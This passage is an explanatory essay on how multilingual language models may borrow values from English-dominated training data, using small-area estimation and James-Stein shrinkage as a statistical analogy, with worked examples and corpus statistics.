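# How low-resource languages borrow values from high-resource ones inside a shared model

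## Languages, shared models and what counts as a value

A multilingual language model is a single neural network that reads and writes many languages. Most of its training text is in English and a few other languages, with little or none in several thousand others. Researchers call a language low-resource when people building models can find little text, few tools and few test sets for it, however many people speak it. A dominant language, usually English, is one that supplies a large share of a model's training data. A model's behaviour in a low-resource language, including what it approves of, advises and refuses to help with, depends a good deal on what it learned in other languages.

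Suppose a man in Ibadan, in south-western Nigeria, asks a chatbot in Yoruba whether it is wrong to stop sending money to an uncle who paid for his schooling. A current model will probably reply in passable Yoruba and give a definite view, perhaps that he should secure his own finances first and explain himself kindly. Yet it was trained on very little Yoruba text. *AfriqueLLM* (2026), a study of training data for African languages, counts about 90 million Yoruba tokens (the word fragments a model processes) in *FineWeb2* (2025), a non-English web collection. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) counts about 17 trillion tokens in FineWeb, the English counterpart. The two counts may split words differently, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but it is well over 100,000 to one. With so little Yoruba in the training data, it is unclear where the model's view about the uncle came from.

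Some of what a model says in a low-resource language may be local. Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, wrote twenty advice questions free of cultural cues, put them to five models in six languages, and collected ten answers to each. A judge model scored the answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew lower than those in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. They then translated every answer into English and used the judge model to identify which culture it reflected. It mostly picked the culture associated with the language of the question. The language therefore brings some local material into the answer, but this is weaker evidence about values, since an answer that mentions Nairobi could be labelled "African" while giving the same advice an American would get.

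### One set of parameters

A multilingual model normally uses the same parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, for every language. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model predicts the next token in a stretch of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct token more likely. Yoruba and English sentences change the same parameters, but English sentences do so far more often. What the model has learned from English about debt, family and duty is therefore available when it answers in Yoruba. This resembles partial pooling in statistics, where an estimate for a small group draws on data from larger ones.

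How far English outweighs the rest is hard to say for most commercial models. Even developers who release their models' parameters often reveal little about the data beyond the token count, as Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, complain. Documented corpora have to stand in. HPLT 3.0, an open collection of web text in almost 200 languages, runs to some 30 trillion tokens. Divided by that total, the counts of Oepen and colleagues give these shares:

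| Language | Tokens | Share of whole corpus |
|---|---|---|
| English | about 16 trillion | 55% |
| Spanish | 658 billion | 2.2% |
| French | 584 billion | 1.9% |
| Czech | 126 billion | 0.4% |
| Finnish | 73 billion | 0.2% |
| Basque | 3.2 billion | 0.01% |

The English share of a corpus is partly its builders' choice. In the same comparison, English makes up 78% of FineWeb and FineWeb2 together, and 35% of the previous HPLT release. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* put English at nearly half of all URLs on the web in August 2026.

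The limited text available in a low-resource language can also be unrepresentative. Oepen and colleagues found up to 25 languages, many of them African, in which biblical websites supplied more than half the documents. For Bemba, a language of Zambia, the figure rounds to 100%. A model that learned its values only from Bemba web text would learn them from scripture and religious commentary, which poorly represent what Bemba speakers think about most things.

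Some of the borrowing happens before training, when English text is translated to enlarge a low-resource corpus. *YoNER* (2026) combines about 347 megabytes of Yoruba from web crawls, Wikipedia and news outlets such as BBC Yorùbá with over a gigabyte of text machine-translated from English, for a total of 1.93 gigabytes. More than four-fifths of this Yoruba corpus was originally English.

### Resource classes

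The usual yardstick for how well supplied a language is comes from Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020), in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*. They sorted nearly 2,500 languages by two counts. One was labelled datasets, meaning text or speech that people have annotated for a task, which they took from two standard catalogues. The other was unlabelled text, for which they used the number of Wikipedia pages. Six classes came out:

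| Class | Name | What the languages have | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | virtually no data of either sort | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | some unlabelled text, almost no labelled data | 222 | 1.0 billion | Bhojpuri, Greenlandic |
| 2 | Hopefuls | a small set of labelled datasets | 19 | 300 million | Zulu, Maltese |
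| 3 | Rising Stars | a strong web presence, too little labelled data | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Hebrew |
| 4 | Underdogs | plenty of unlabelled text, less labelled data than class 5 | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Korean |
| 5 | Winners | plenty of both | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Spanish |

The number of speakers a language has is a poor predictor of its class. *Bridging Gaps in Natural Language Processing for Yorùbá* (2025) gives Yoruba over 47 million speakers, and *OpenBibleTTS* (2026), a speech collection for 37 languages, lists it in class 2. Maltese, with roughly half a million speakers, is also in class 2. Joshi and colleagues open by comparing two national languages. One has 29 million native speakers, 2 million Wikipedia articles and 69 catalogued datasets, while the other has 18 million native speakers, 5,500 articles and two datasets.

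The gap within such pairs comes mostly from money and institutions. Governments and companies have paid for corpora and tools in the class 5 languages for decades. Yoruba also has less text because English is the main language of government and much of the schooling in Nigeria, so Yoruba speakers do a good deal of their writing in English.

The classes are rough. *NaijaNLP* (2025), a survey of Nigerian languages, notes that researchers have no agreed definition of "low-resource" and that the label covers over 90% of the world's languages. *Shoulders of Giants* (2024), which uses a 2022 revision of the classes, finds that English is an outlier even within class 5. Languages in the same class can also have very different amounts of text. Joshi and colleagues put both Swahili and Yoruba in class 2, but *AfriqueLLM* counts 2.9 billion tokens of Swahili across three corpora and only 258 million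 of Yoruba. An experiment that compares "class 2 languages" with "class 5 languages" may therefore average over an elevenfold difference in data within class 2.

### What post-training adds

A pretrained network can continue a text in almost any voice, pious or cynical. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions, adhere to certain norms and refuse harmful requests. Post-training commonly has two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from prompts paired with good answers. In preference alignment, people or another model score several answers to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like those that scored well.

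Apertus, a Swiss model with fully public training data, is an example of where the norms can come from. Hernández-Cano and colleagues collected 72,698 ideologically controversial prompts, some picked out by a classifier and others added from other collections. A judge model then graded answers to those prompts by how well they fitted the Swiss AI Charter, a set of eleven principles written with Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality and consensus-building in mind. In a survey of Swiss residents, average agreement with the principles was 97.3%. If the man in Ibadan asks Apertus his question, he is using a model whose answers on contested subjects were tuned toward a Swiss charter. Many Nigerians might endorse that charter, since its principles include preventing harm and keeping humans in control, but the developers surveyed only people in Switzerland.

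Post-training covers far fewer languages than pretraining. Apertus, a Swiss model, was trained on 1,811 languages in pretraining and 149 in post-training. Its dedicated African-language set has 7,339 of the 4.18 million post-training examples, under 0.2%, while Romansh, a Swiss language with about 60,000 speakers, has some 46,000. A language's share of the post-training data evidently depends as much on who builds the model as on who speaks the language.

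Post-training data is often more English than pretraining data, but the evidence is patchier than the claim's popularity suggests. Baiamonte, Zeinalipour and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-SFT*, call fine-tuning datasets "overwhelmingly English-centric". *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which describes a translation system for 1,600 languages, starts from instruction data in just ten languages. English makes up 53% of that data, and another 18% is mixed-language material, largely English with computer code. The English share is higher than in the pretraining corpus HPLT 3.0 only if the mixed material is counted. In Apertus, by contrast, multilingual and regional sets make up over half of the fine-tuning examples. Both projects use fewer languages in post-training than in pretraining.

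The reason is cost. Crawlers can collect trillions of tokens of pretraining text, but people have to write or rate post-training examples, or generate them with a strong model and find a speaker of the language to check them. English examples already exist, so developers reuse them. Instruction-following also spreads from one language to others. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) cites earlier work in which models learned to follow instructions in many languages without any non-English examples. A company whose model already follows instructions in Yoruba has little commercial reason to pay Yoruba raters, and English-language norms may well spread along with the instruction-following.

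When developers add a small language, they often add exercises about the language itself. *Omnilingual MT* widens its coverage with translation datasets. The Romansh examples in Apertus consist of dictionary entries, sentence translations and tasks that require distinguishing regional varieties. These examples can teach a model how Romansh speakers phrase things without teaching it much about what they would approve of.

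### Measuring a model's values

A model's values are stable tendencies in what it endorses, recommends or refuses, measured from its answers. A model can have values in this sense without believing anything. Because the tendency must be stable, a model that answers yes five times and no five times to the same question has shown no value on that question. Researchers look for these tendencies in survey answers, choices and refusals.

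Surveys are the most common way to measure a model's values. A researcher gives the model items from a questionnaire such as the World Values Survey, which pollsters put to people in many countries, and compares its answers with those of a national sample. The human baseline is an advantage, but a questionnaire covers only the topics its designers chose, and a translated item can carry the assumptions of the language it came from. In *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing*, a review of over fifty papers, Bagheri Nezhad (2026) adds that open-ended questions can lead to different conclusions from multiple-choice ones, because fixed options suppress uncertainty and locally plausible answers. This matters for cases like that of the man in Ibadan, who did not ask his chatbot to choose from a list.

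Other studies make the model choose, for example by saying which of two people a self-driving car should spare or voting for one of several budgets. This forces trade-offs that a survey respondent can avoid by agreeing with everything. It also rules out replies that a thoughtful person might prefer, such as rejecting both options or asking who the two people are. The model's choices in a test also may not match how it acts. Bagheri Nezhad reports a study in which models working as agents on live websites showed markedly weaker cultural awareness than they did in simpler tests.

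Refusals come closest to what a deployed model does. They are measured by the harmful-compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 61 model configurations 315 such requests in each of ten languages, repeating each request ten times. They did this because single runs are noisy. In their simulations, the underlying pattern accounted for 24% of the variation after one run and 73% after ten. A judge model scored each answer from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (a safe refusal), and they counted scores of 4 and above as safe.

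A high refusal rate can still mislead. A model that fails to understand a request in Javanese may produce something harmless, and the judge will credit it with good values. Zhang and colleagues checked for this in the one model family where they suspected it and found incomprehension in 2.2% of cases, so the problem is manageable for strong models and languages of that size. Replies other than refusal can also be acceptable. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a ten-language testing exercise, scored acceptability separately from refusal and tracked how often the judge model disagreed with human annotators. The deeper limitation is that refusal tests cover topics such as weapons, theft and self-harm, where developers have written rules, but not family relationships, such as how to treat an uncle.

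### Languages, countries and cultures

Most of these studies test whether a model's values fit a group of people identified by language or country, but neither is the same as a culture. Arabic is an official language from Morocco to Iraq, in states that differ widely on family law, alcohol and the role of religion in government. People use English in Lagos, Mumbai and Dallas. If a model's answer to an Arabic prompt matches Egyptian survey data, a researcher can report good alignment with Egypt or poor alignment with Morocco.

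The training data do not match these boundaries either. Oepen and colleagues trace 46% of the Portuguese documents in HPLT 3.0 to Brazilian web addresses and 8% to addresses from Portugal, so whatever a model learns from Portuguese text is likely to lean Brazilian. Corpus builders also draw the lines between languages differently. *AfriqueLLM* counts Moroccan Arabic separately from Standard Arabic, which changes how much data "Arabic" appears to have.

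Test design can make the effects of language and country harder to separate. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), which grounds its safety tests in particular countries, found that general language ability alone did not explain the differences in safety among ten leading models, but it could not tell whether country or language was responsible for them. Separating the two would require testing the same country's scenarios in several languages and several countries' scenarios in the same language.

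Even Yoruba, which looks like an easier case than Arabic, is spoken in Nigeria, Benin and Togo and has large numbers of both Muslim and Christian speakers. A Pentecostal accountant in Lagos and a Muslim farmer in Benin could ask about the uncle in nearly the same words and hope for different answers.

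## Partial pooling and small-area estimation

Developers have plenty of data overall but very little for most languages, and national statistical offices have much the same problem with districts. A household survey may interview enough people to describe a country well but only a handful in any one district. Small-area estimation, the branch of statistics for this situation, combines the few answers from a district with a prediction based on data from everywhere else. Statisticians have worked out quite precisely when this helps and whom it hurts.

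*Guidelines to Small Area Estimation for Poverty Mapping*, a World Bank manual (Corral, Molina and colleagues, 2022), describes a typical case. Mexico's household income survey is designed to give poverty figures for the 31 states and Mexico City every two years. Officials must also produce figures for every municipality every five years, but the survey alone cannot supply them all with adequate precision. A much larger survey would cost too much and lead to more fieldwork errors.

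Survey data can be very scarce for small areas. Fuglstad, Li and Wakefield (2021), in *The Two Cultures for Prevalence Mapping*, estimated measles vaccination among Nigerian one-year-olds from a 2018 survey of 1,389 clusters, each a small group of households. The survey provided a decent sample for each of the 36 states and the federal capital, but it averaged fewer than two clusters for each of the 774 local government areas. It had no observations in 144 of those areas, where health officers still have to decide how many doses to order.

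The simplest approach is to use only each district's own respondents. Statisticians call this no pooling, and the result a direct estimate. Its errors would cancel out over many repeated samples, but a single estimate from three people can be far off. Complete pooling, the opposite extreme, gives every district the same figure, such as the national average. That figure is stable but wrong for every district that differs from the average. It is the simplest synthetic estimate, meaning one that comes entirely from other groups' data. Partial pooling takes a weighted average of the direct and synthetic estimates, with more weight on the direct estimate where the local sample is larger.

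### The weight on local data

Suppose a survey asks people across a country how strongly they agree, from 0 to 10, that an adult should go on supporting a relative who paid for his schooling. In one district the true average, the figure one would get by asking everybody, is 4. Going by the rest of the country, a statistician would predict 7. (The numbers are invented.)

How far to trust the district's own respondents depends on two quantities. The between-district variance, A, measures how far true averages tend to be from their predictions. In this example, A is 1, so a typical district's true average is about one point from its prediction. The sampling variance, D, measures the error in a direct estimate from limited data. If individual answers within a district have a variance of 8, a random sample of n people gives D = 8/n. D is therefore 4 with two respondents, a typical error of two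 points, and 0.1 with eighty.

The best weight follows from a little algebra. Write m for the prediction, u for the district's true departure from it, and e for the sampling error. The true value is m + u and the direct estimate is m + u + e. Putting weight w on the direct estimate and 1 − w on the prediction gives m + w(u + e), which misses the true value by

we − (1 − w)u.

If u and e are unrelated and average zero, the squared error averaged over all districts is

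w²D + (1 − w)²A.

The w²D term is the cost of listening to a noisy sample, and the (1 − w)²A term is the cost of ignoring real local differences. The sum is smallest where wD = (1 − w)A. Solving for w gives the pooling weight, γ:

γ = A / (A + D)

estimate = γ × direct estimate + (1 − γ) × prediction

With this weight, the average squared error is γD, which is always less than both D, the error with no pooling, and A, the error with complete pooling.

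In the standard normal model, true values follow a bell curve with variance A around their predictions, and direct estimates follow a bell curve with variance D around the true values. Datta and Ghosh (2012) derive the weighted average from this model in their review, *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation*. They also show that it has the smallest mean squared error of all unbiased estimates that are linear in the data, whatever the shape of the distributions.

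With two respondents in the example, γ = 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, so their answers get a fifth of the weight. Over repeated samples the direct estimate averages 4, so the pooled estimate averages 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 7 = 6.4. This movement from 4 to 6.4 is called shrinkage, and 7 is the shrinkage target. With eighty respondents, γ rises to about 0.91 and the pooled estimate averages about 4.27. The district would usually appear to favour supporting the relative in the small survey and to be mildly against it in the large one, even though its residents' opinions are the same in both cases.

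For this district, then, pooling makes the estimate from two respondents worse. The pooled estimate is off by 2.4 points on average, which contributes 2.4² = 5.76 to the mean squared error, and the remaining sampling noise adds γ²D = 0.16. The total is 5.92, compared with 4 for the direct estimate. Averaged over all districts, however, the mean squared error is 0.8 with pooling and 4 without it.

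The statistician has a good defence: she doesn't know that the true value is 4, only that two people gave answers averaging 4. Under the normal model, the districts where that happens have true averages centred on 6.4, because most of them are fairly ordinary places where the survey happened to find two unusual people. A district whose true average is 4 is three standard deviations from its prediction, and only about one in 370 districts is that far out.

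### Predictions from the features of an area

The 7 in the example could be a national average, but that would leave out everything the statistician knows about the district. In 1979 Robert Fay and Roger Herriot estimated income per head for American places with fewer than 1,000 residents. According to Datta and Ghosh, Fay and Herriot predicted the logarithm of each place's income from the income of its county, tax returns and housing data from the previous census. They then pooled that prediction with the survey's direct estimate.

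The Fay-Herriot model consists of two equations for each area:

true value = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + u

direct estimate = true value + e

The x's are covariates, or known features of each area, and a regression chooses the β's that fit best across all the areas. As before, u has variance A. The sampling error e has a different variance in each area, so γ also differs by area. The final estimate for an area with a large sample is close to its direct estimate, while an area with no sample has γ = 0, so its estimate is just the regression prediction.

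A now measures only the differences that the covariates leave unexplained. Better covariates therefore make A smaller and increase borrowing. This usually helps an unusual district, because better covariates also give it a more accurate target, and even strong shrinkage toward a good target does little harm. Suppose that schooling was free in some districts, so that few people there owe a relative anything, and the statistician adds school fees to the regression. The prediction for the district at 4 might fall from 7 to 4.5, and A from 1 to 0.25. With two respondents, γ drops to about 0.06, so the district's own answers hardly count, yet the expected squared error falls from 5.92 to about 0.24.

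The Fay-Herriot model is still in everyday use. *Fully Bayesian Benchmarking for Small Area Models with Count Data* (2026) calls it one of the principal models for area-level data, and *Bayesian Benchmarking Small Area Estimation via Entropic Tilting* (2024) calls it the gold standard. The US Census Bureau uses it to estimate poverty in counties and states, and the Department of Education uses those estimates to divide federal money among school districts, so shrinkage directly affects budgets.

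Datta and Ghosh estimate the 1979 median income of four-person families in 15 south-eastern states. Their only covariate is each state's median from the previous census, scaled up for income growth since. In one version of the model, pooling lowers Maryland's direct estimate from $26,235 to $25,227 and raises West Virginia's from $18,274 to $19,027. In a simplified version that gives every state the same sampling variance, pooling cuts the estimated error by between 21% and 62%. The reduction is smallest for Maryland, whose census figure was the highest of the fifteen. Even with a good covariate, an area at the edge of the data gains less from pooling because the regression has little data from similar areas.

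The statistician has to estimate A from the data. Direct estimates vary around their predictions with variance A + D, so the statistician measures that variance and subtracts D. In the running example, this would give 5 − 4 = 1. The result is unreliable when there are few areas. With only 20 districts, the measured variance would fall below 4 by chance more than a quarter of the time, making the estimate of A negative. Statisticians usually then set A to zero. Corral and colleagues point out that this makes γ zero everywhere, so even areas with large samples get estimates that ignore their own data. Some newer methods force the estimate of A to be positive for this reason.

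### The James-Stein result

The case for pooling so far rests on a picture of districts scattered around their predictions. In the 1950s and early 1960s Charles Stein and his student Willard James proved something stronger, without assuming that the groups resemble each other at all. Take k groups whose direct estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with the same variance D. Choose any fixed point as the target, measure all the direct estimates from it, and let S be the sum of their squares. The James-Stein estimate for each group is

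(1 − (k − 2)D/S) × direct estimate.

If k is three or more, the expected total squared error is lower than that of the direct estimates, whatever the true values are. With two groups, k − 2 is zero, so the formula returns the direct estimates unchanged.

A rough intuition is that noise pushes direct estimates outward. It adds kD to S on average, so the estimates tend to lie further from the target than the true values do, and pulling them all in a little corrects for this. A large S suggests that the groups are far from the target, so the formula shrinks them less. The condition is needed because the amount of shrinkage is learned from the data, and with one or two groups S is too erratic to set it well. Somebody who already knew A and the right prediction could benefit from pooling, on average, even with a single group.

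If the target is the groups' own average, the statistician has to estimate that too, which raises the minimum number of groups from three to four. *Multi-Task Averaging* (Feldman, Gupta and Frigyik, 2011) gives the formula with k − 3 in place of k − 2, and *The Future of Indirect Evidence* (Efron, 2010) states the theorem for four or more groups. *Multi-Task Averaging* also treats Stein's work as early evidence for multi-task learning, in which one model learns several related tasks together.

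The standard illustration is from baseball. Early in the 1970 season the statistician Carl Morris collected the batting averages of 18 players who had each batted 45 times. The James-Stein formula pulled each of them toward the group average of 0.265, and Morris compared the results with what the players did over the rest of the season. Efron's table includes these five:

| Player | First 45 at-bats | James-Stein estimate | Rest of season |
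|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | 0.400 | 0.294 | 0.346 |
| Howard | 0.356 | 0.285 | 0.276 |
| Rodriguez | 0.222 | 0.256 | 0.226 |
| Munson | 0.178 | 0.247 | 0.316 |
| Alvis | 0.156 | 0.242 | 0.200 |

The James-Stein estimates kept about a fifth of each player's distance from the average, which happens to match the γ of 0.2 in the survey example. *Partial exchangeability of the prior via shuffling* (2014) reports a total squared error of 0.086 for the early averages and 0.027 for the James-Stein estimates. Shrinkage worked very well for Howard and Munson but made the estimate worse for Rodriguez, whose early average was almost exactly right.

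Bradley Efron and Morris deliberately included Roberto Clemente in the data because he was an unusually good hitter, which should have made him hard for the method to estimate. The method's estimate for him, 0.294, missed by about as much as the average from his first 45 at-bats, because he had been lucky in those at-bats. But any baseball fan in 1970 would have known that 0.294 was too low for Clemente. Efron uses the term "the Clemente problem" to describe how a low total error can hide poor estimates for the genuinely unusual cases.

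An outlier also reduces the benefit of pooling for everyone else. When *Partial exchangeability of the prior via shuffling* altered the data to make Clemente's start even better, S increased, so the formula shrank all the players' estimates less.

### The break-even distance

James and Stein's guarantee covers the total error but, as *A New Model Variance Estimator for an Area Level Small Area Model* (2017) notes, not the error of each component. The normal model shows exactly for which groups pooling makes the estimate less accurate.

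Let d be the distance between a district's true value and its prediction. The pooled estimate misses by (1 − γ)d on average and carries sampling noise of γ²D, so its mean squared error for that district is

(1 − γ)²d² + γ²D.

The direct estimate has an error of D. Pooling is therefore better when (1 − γ)²d² is less than (1 − γ²)D, or, after dividing both sides by (1 − γ)², when

d² < D(1 + γ)/(1 − γ).

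Substituting A/(A + D) for γ turns the right-hand side into 2A + D. Shrinkage therefore makes the estimate worse on average for any district whose true value is more than √(2A + D) from its prediction. With two respondents, that threshold is √6, or about 2.45 points. The district at 4 is three points from its prediction, so shrinkage makes its estimate worse on average.

| Distance from prediction | Direct, 2 respondents | Pooled, 2 respondents | Direct, 80 respondents | Pooled, 80 respondents |
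|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.16 | 0.100 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 0.80 | 0.100 | 0.091 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 2.72 | 0.100 | 0.116 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 5.92 | 0.100 | 0.157 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 10.40 | 0.100 | 0.215 |

With eighty respondents, the break-even distance shrinks to about 1.45 points, so pooling makes the estimates worse for more districts. If the true values follow a bell curve, this affects about 15% of districts, compared with 1.4% with two respondents. But the added error is trivial, with the district at 4 having an error of 0.157 instead of 0.1. With two respondents, pooling adds much more error for the few districts it harms.

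Those percentages assume a bell curve, which may not hold. Suppose a tenth of the country's districts lie in one mountain region where people see family debts quite differently. Most of that region may then be past the break-even distance, and pooling will give its people worse estimates on every question where they differ from the rest of the country. The national average error can still be very low. Fixing the region's estimates would require a covariate for the region or many more interviews there.

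A cruder protection limits how far pooling can move any estimate. *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* (2022) describes James-Stein estimates as doing much worse than direct ones for values far from the bulk, and discusses "limited translation" estimators, which cap the shrinkage. If no estimate in the survey example may move more than one point from its direct value, and all the errors are normal, the expected squared error for the district at 4 drops from 5.92 to about 3.77, slightly better than with no pooling. The average error over all districts rises from 0.8 to about 2, because the cap also limits useful corrections in ordinary districts. That is still half the error of the direct estimates, so the cap seems reasonable for anyone who cares about the worst-served groups.

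### Estimates that are too alike

Pooled estimates are also less spread out than the true values. A pooled estimate differs from its prediction by γ(u + e), which has variance γ²(A + D) = γA. In the example, the true district averages have a variance of 1, while their pooled estimates from two respondents have a variance of 0.2. The direct estimates are too spread out, with a variance of A + D = 5.

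This matters when someone uses the estimates to describe differences. Suppose a ministry wants to know how many of 1,000 districts have a true average below 5.5, and every district has the same prediction of 7. If the true averages follow a bell curve, about 67 districts fall below 5.5. The direct estimates would put about 251 there, and the pooled estimates would probably put none. Each pooled estimate is a sensible guess about its own district, but together they make the districts look more alike than they are.

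Thomas Louis proved in 1984 that this happens in the normal model, and Malay Ghosh extended the proof to other distributions in 1992. *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (2011), a thesis on disease mapping, sets out the general theorem. It also cites a finding by Andrew Gelman and Phillip Price that the effect is especially strong in areas with few expected cases. Differences on a map of pooled estimates therefore partly reflect differences in sample size. If two districts both have a true value of 4, but one has eighty respondents and the other has two, their estimates will on average be 4.27 and 6.4. A reader could easily conclude that the sparsely sampled district is more conventional.

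Constrained estimators restore the spread. *Evaluating Organizational Effectiveness in Multi-Site Randomized Trials via Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling* (2026) uses the version that goes back to Louis and Ghosh. This version multiplies each pooled estimate's deviation from the overall mean by the ratio of the estimated true standard deviation to the standard deviation of the pooled estimates. In the survey example, that ratio is 1/√γ, about 2.24. The expected estimate for the district at 4 moves from 6.4 to about 5.66, and the variance across districts returns to 1.

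Restoring the spread costs some accuracy on average, though not much here. With two respondents per district and normal errors, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Squared error, district at 4 | Average squared error | Variance of the estimates (truth: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 4.00 | 4.00 | 5.0 |
| Complete pooling | 9.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Partial pooling | 5.92 | 0.80 | 0.2 |
| Partial pooling, capped at one point | 3.77 | 2.00 | 2.3 |
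| Constrained estimator | 3.55 | 1.11 | 1.0 |

The constrained estimator looks like the best compromise on these numbers, and even beats the cap for the unusual district, but it adds no information. Rescaling keeps the estimates in the same order, so if sampling noise has put the wrong district at the bottom, that district stays there and looks more extreme. Rescaling also multiplies every deviation by the same factor, so it doesn't close the gap between the district with eighty respondents and the one with two.

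Benchmarking is another common adjustment, with a different purpose. Pooled district estimates often don't average out to the national figure, which the survey measures well, so statisticians adjust them to match it. Kubokawa and Strawderman (2013), in *Dominance properties of constrained Bayes and empirical Bayes estimators*, describe the aim as improving aggregate properties such as study-wide averages. If the pooled estimates average 7 and the national figure is 6.8, the simplest fix is to subtract 0.2 from every district's estimate. This corrects the national average but leaves the district at 4 almost as badly estimated as before.

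### When to trust a borrowed estimate

Statisticians attach conditions to pooled estimates. The covariates have to predict the outcome, someone has to check the model against the data, and each published figure should come with an accurate measure of its error.

Corral and colleagues illustrate this with an exercise on poverty in Mexican municipalities. They began with 22 candidate covariates, such as piped water, washing machines and secondary schooling. They dropped those that did not help to predict poverty, and then any that largely duplicated the others. Next they checked the model's residuals, which fit a normal distribution reasonably well, with some outliers. The resulting estimates were close to the direct ones where samples were good and differed more where samples were poor.

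In a separate test, they treated a survey of 3.9 million Mexican households as a complete census, to have true values for comparison, and drew 500 samples from it. The direct estimates had almost no bias, but in many municipalities their mean squared error was much larger than that of the model-based estimates. This is about the best evidence for pooling, but it requires true values for the small areas.

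Covariates can go out of date. Many countries hold a census every ten years at best, so a statistician working late in the decade may be predicting poverty from households as they were nine years earlier. *Small area estimation of general indicators in off-census years* (Acero, Molina and Marín, 2026) derives the resulting bias, which in its model equals the change in the covariates since the census multiplied by the regression coefficients. The biased estimate can be less accurate than a direct estimate. The usual error formula also assumes the old census is correct, so the reported error is too small and the gain from pooling looks larger than it is.

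In the survey example, if every district's prediction is too high by the same amount, pooling is worse on average than no pooling once that amount exceeds √(A + D), which is about 2.24 points with two respondents. An error common to every district is fairly easy to catch, since most direct estimates would fall below their predictions. If only a few thinly sampled districts have changed, there may be too little data from them for anyone to notice.

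Reported errors can also be too small because the analyst has treated estimated quantities as known. The uncertainty in a pooled estimate includes the basic γD plus uncertainty about the regression and about A. Datta and Ghosh warn that plugging an estimate of A into the formula leaves out the uncertainty about A and understates the error. The sampling variance D causes a similar problem, because Fay-Herriot treats it as known but the analyst usually estimates it from the same few respondents. If all of them happen to be poor, the estimate of D is zero and the model breaks down for that area.

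Even a correctly calculated standard error describes districts in general. For the district whose true value is 4, the pooled estimate of 6.4 would have a standard error of about 0.9, the square root of 0.8. An official reading those two numbers would think a true value of 4 very unlikely. Corral and colleagues list among the method's drawbacks that the standard error formula is approximately right under the model but can be wrong for a given area.

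The areas with the least data may also differ from the others in ways that affect the estimates. In the Nigerian vaccination survey, insecurity kept field teams from reaching some of the chosen clusters. The problem was worst in Borno, in the north-east, and Fuglstad and colleagues advise caution with the estimates for that state. Places too dangerous for interviewers are probably also hard for vaccinators to reach, so predictions based on calmer districts are likely to overestimate vaccination coverage. Fuglstad and colleagues also found that a popular kind of mapping model, which treats risk as a continuous surface across the country, understated uncertainty at state level.

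Governments sometimes act on borrowed estimates that do not meet these conditions. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Nigeria used poverty estimates from a machine-learning model to guide cash transfers. Corral and colleagues wrote in 2022 that such methods were promising but lacked an accurate estimate of their own error and had not yet undergone rigorous statistical validation.

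## How a shared network pools languages

A statistician who pools districts chooses the model and can look up every weight, whereas the weights for the languages in a language model result from training on all the text together, without anyone choosing them. Researchers do not seem to have applied small-area estimation to the values such a model learns, so the analogy between districts and languages needs an argument, which could be wrong.

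It runs through multi-task learning. If each language counts as a task, a known result from that field leads back to the James-Stein formula.

### Shrinkage from a penalty

Suppose m groups each supply one measurement, x, with an error variance of 1. A learner has to pick an estimate θ for each group and a single centre, c, that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ [(θ − x)² + λ(θ − c)²]

The first term grows as an estimate moves away from its group's own data, and the second grows as it moves away from the centre, c. The number λ sets the weight of the second term. *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* proves that the best c is the average of the measurements, and that each estimate keeps 1/(1 + λ) of its group's distance from that average. S is the sum of the squared distances of the measurements from the average. If S is larger than m − 3 and λ = (m − 3)/(S − (m − 3)), the estimates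 are exactly James and Stein's. In the baseball data, the estimates kept about a fifth of each player's distance from the average, so λ was about 4.

Under the squared penalty, the group furthest from the centre moves furthest towards it. The same paper recommends a method that uses λ|θ − c| instead, which caps how far any estimate can move, so a group far from the centre keeps most of its difference.

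This version treats all groups alike, whereas languages differ enormously in how much data they have. Write n for the amount of evidence on some question in a language's text, and ȳ for the value which that evidence averages to. Split the model's value for the language into a shared part, w, and a local departure, v. (In the survey algebra w was a weight, but here it is a value.) Training then minimises, over all languages,

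Σ [n(ȳ − w − v)² + λv²]

For a given w, the best v satisfies n(ȳ − w − v) = λv, so v = n(ȳ − w)/(n + λ). Adding w back gives

model's value = γȳ + (1 − γ)w, with γ = n/(n + λ).

This is the pooling weight from the survey example in a different form. There, D was σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of single answers, so A/(A + D) equals n/(n + σ²/A), and λ takes the place of σ²/A. With σ² = 8 and A = 1, two respondents give 2/(2 + 8) = 0.2, as before. The best λ therefore gets smaller as the differences between communities grow.

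The algebra leaves open what n should count. In a survey, n is the number of respondents, but it isn't obvious how many pieces of evidence about family duty a million Yoruba tokens contain, so token counts are a crude stand-in for n.

### Why the target can be close to English

The shared value w also comes out of the minimisation. Putting the best v back into the sum leaves

Σ [nλ/(n + λ)] (ȳ − w)²

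so w is a weighted average of the languages' own values, and each language's weight is nλ/(n + λ). This weight levels off. However much text a language has, its weight never exceeds λ, because the objective can fit a data-rich language almost perfectly through that language's own v. Moving w closer to it gains very little.

The result is different if training fits the shared part to the raw data alone and adds the local departures afterwards. Then w minimises Σ n(ȳ − w)², and each language's weight is simply n. With λ = 10 and three languages of very different sizes, the two procedures give:

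| Language | n | Share of w, joint penalised fit | Share of w, raw data alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 1,000 | 49.8% | 90.8% |
| Middle | 100 | 45.7% | 9.1% |
| Smallest | 1 | 4.6% | 0.1% |

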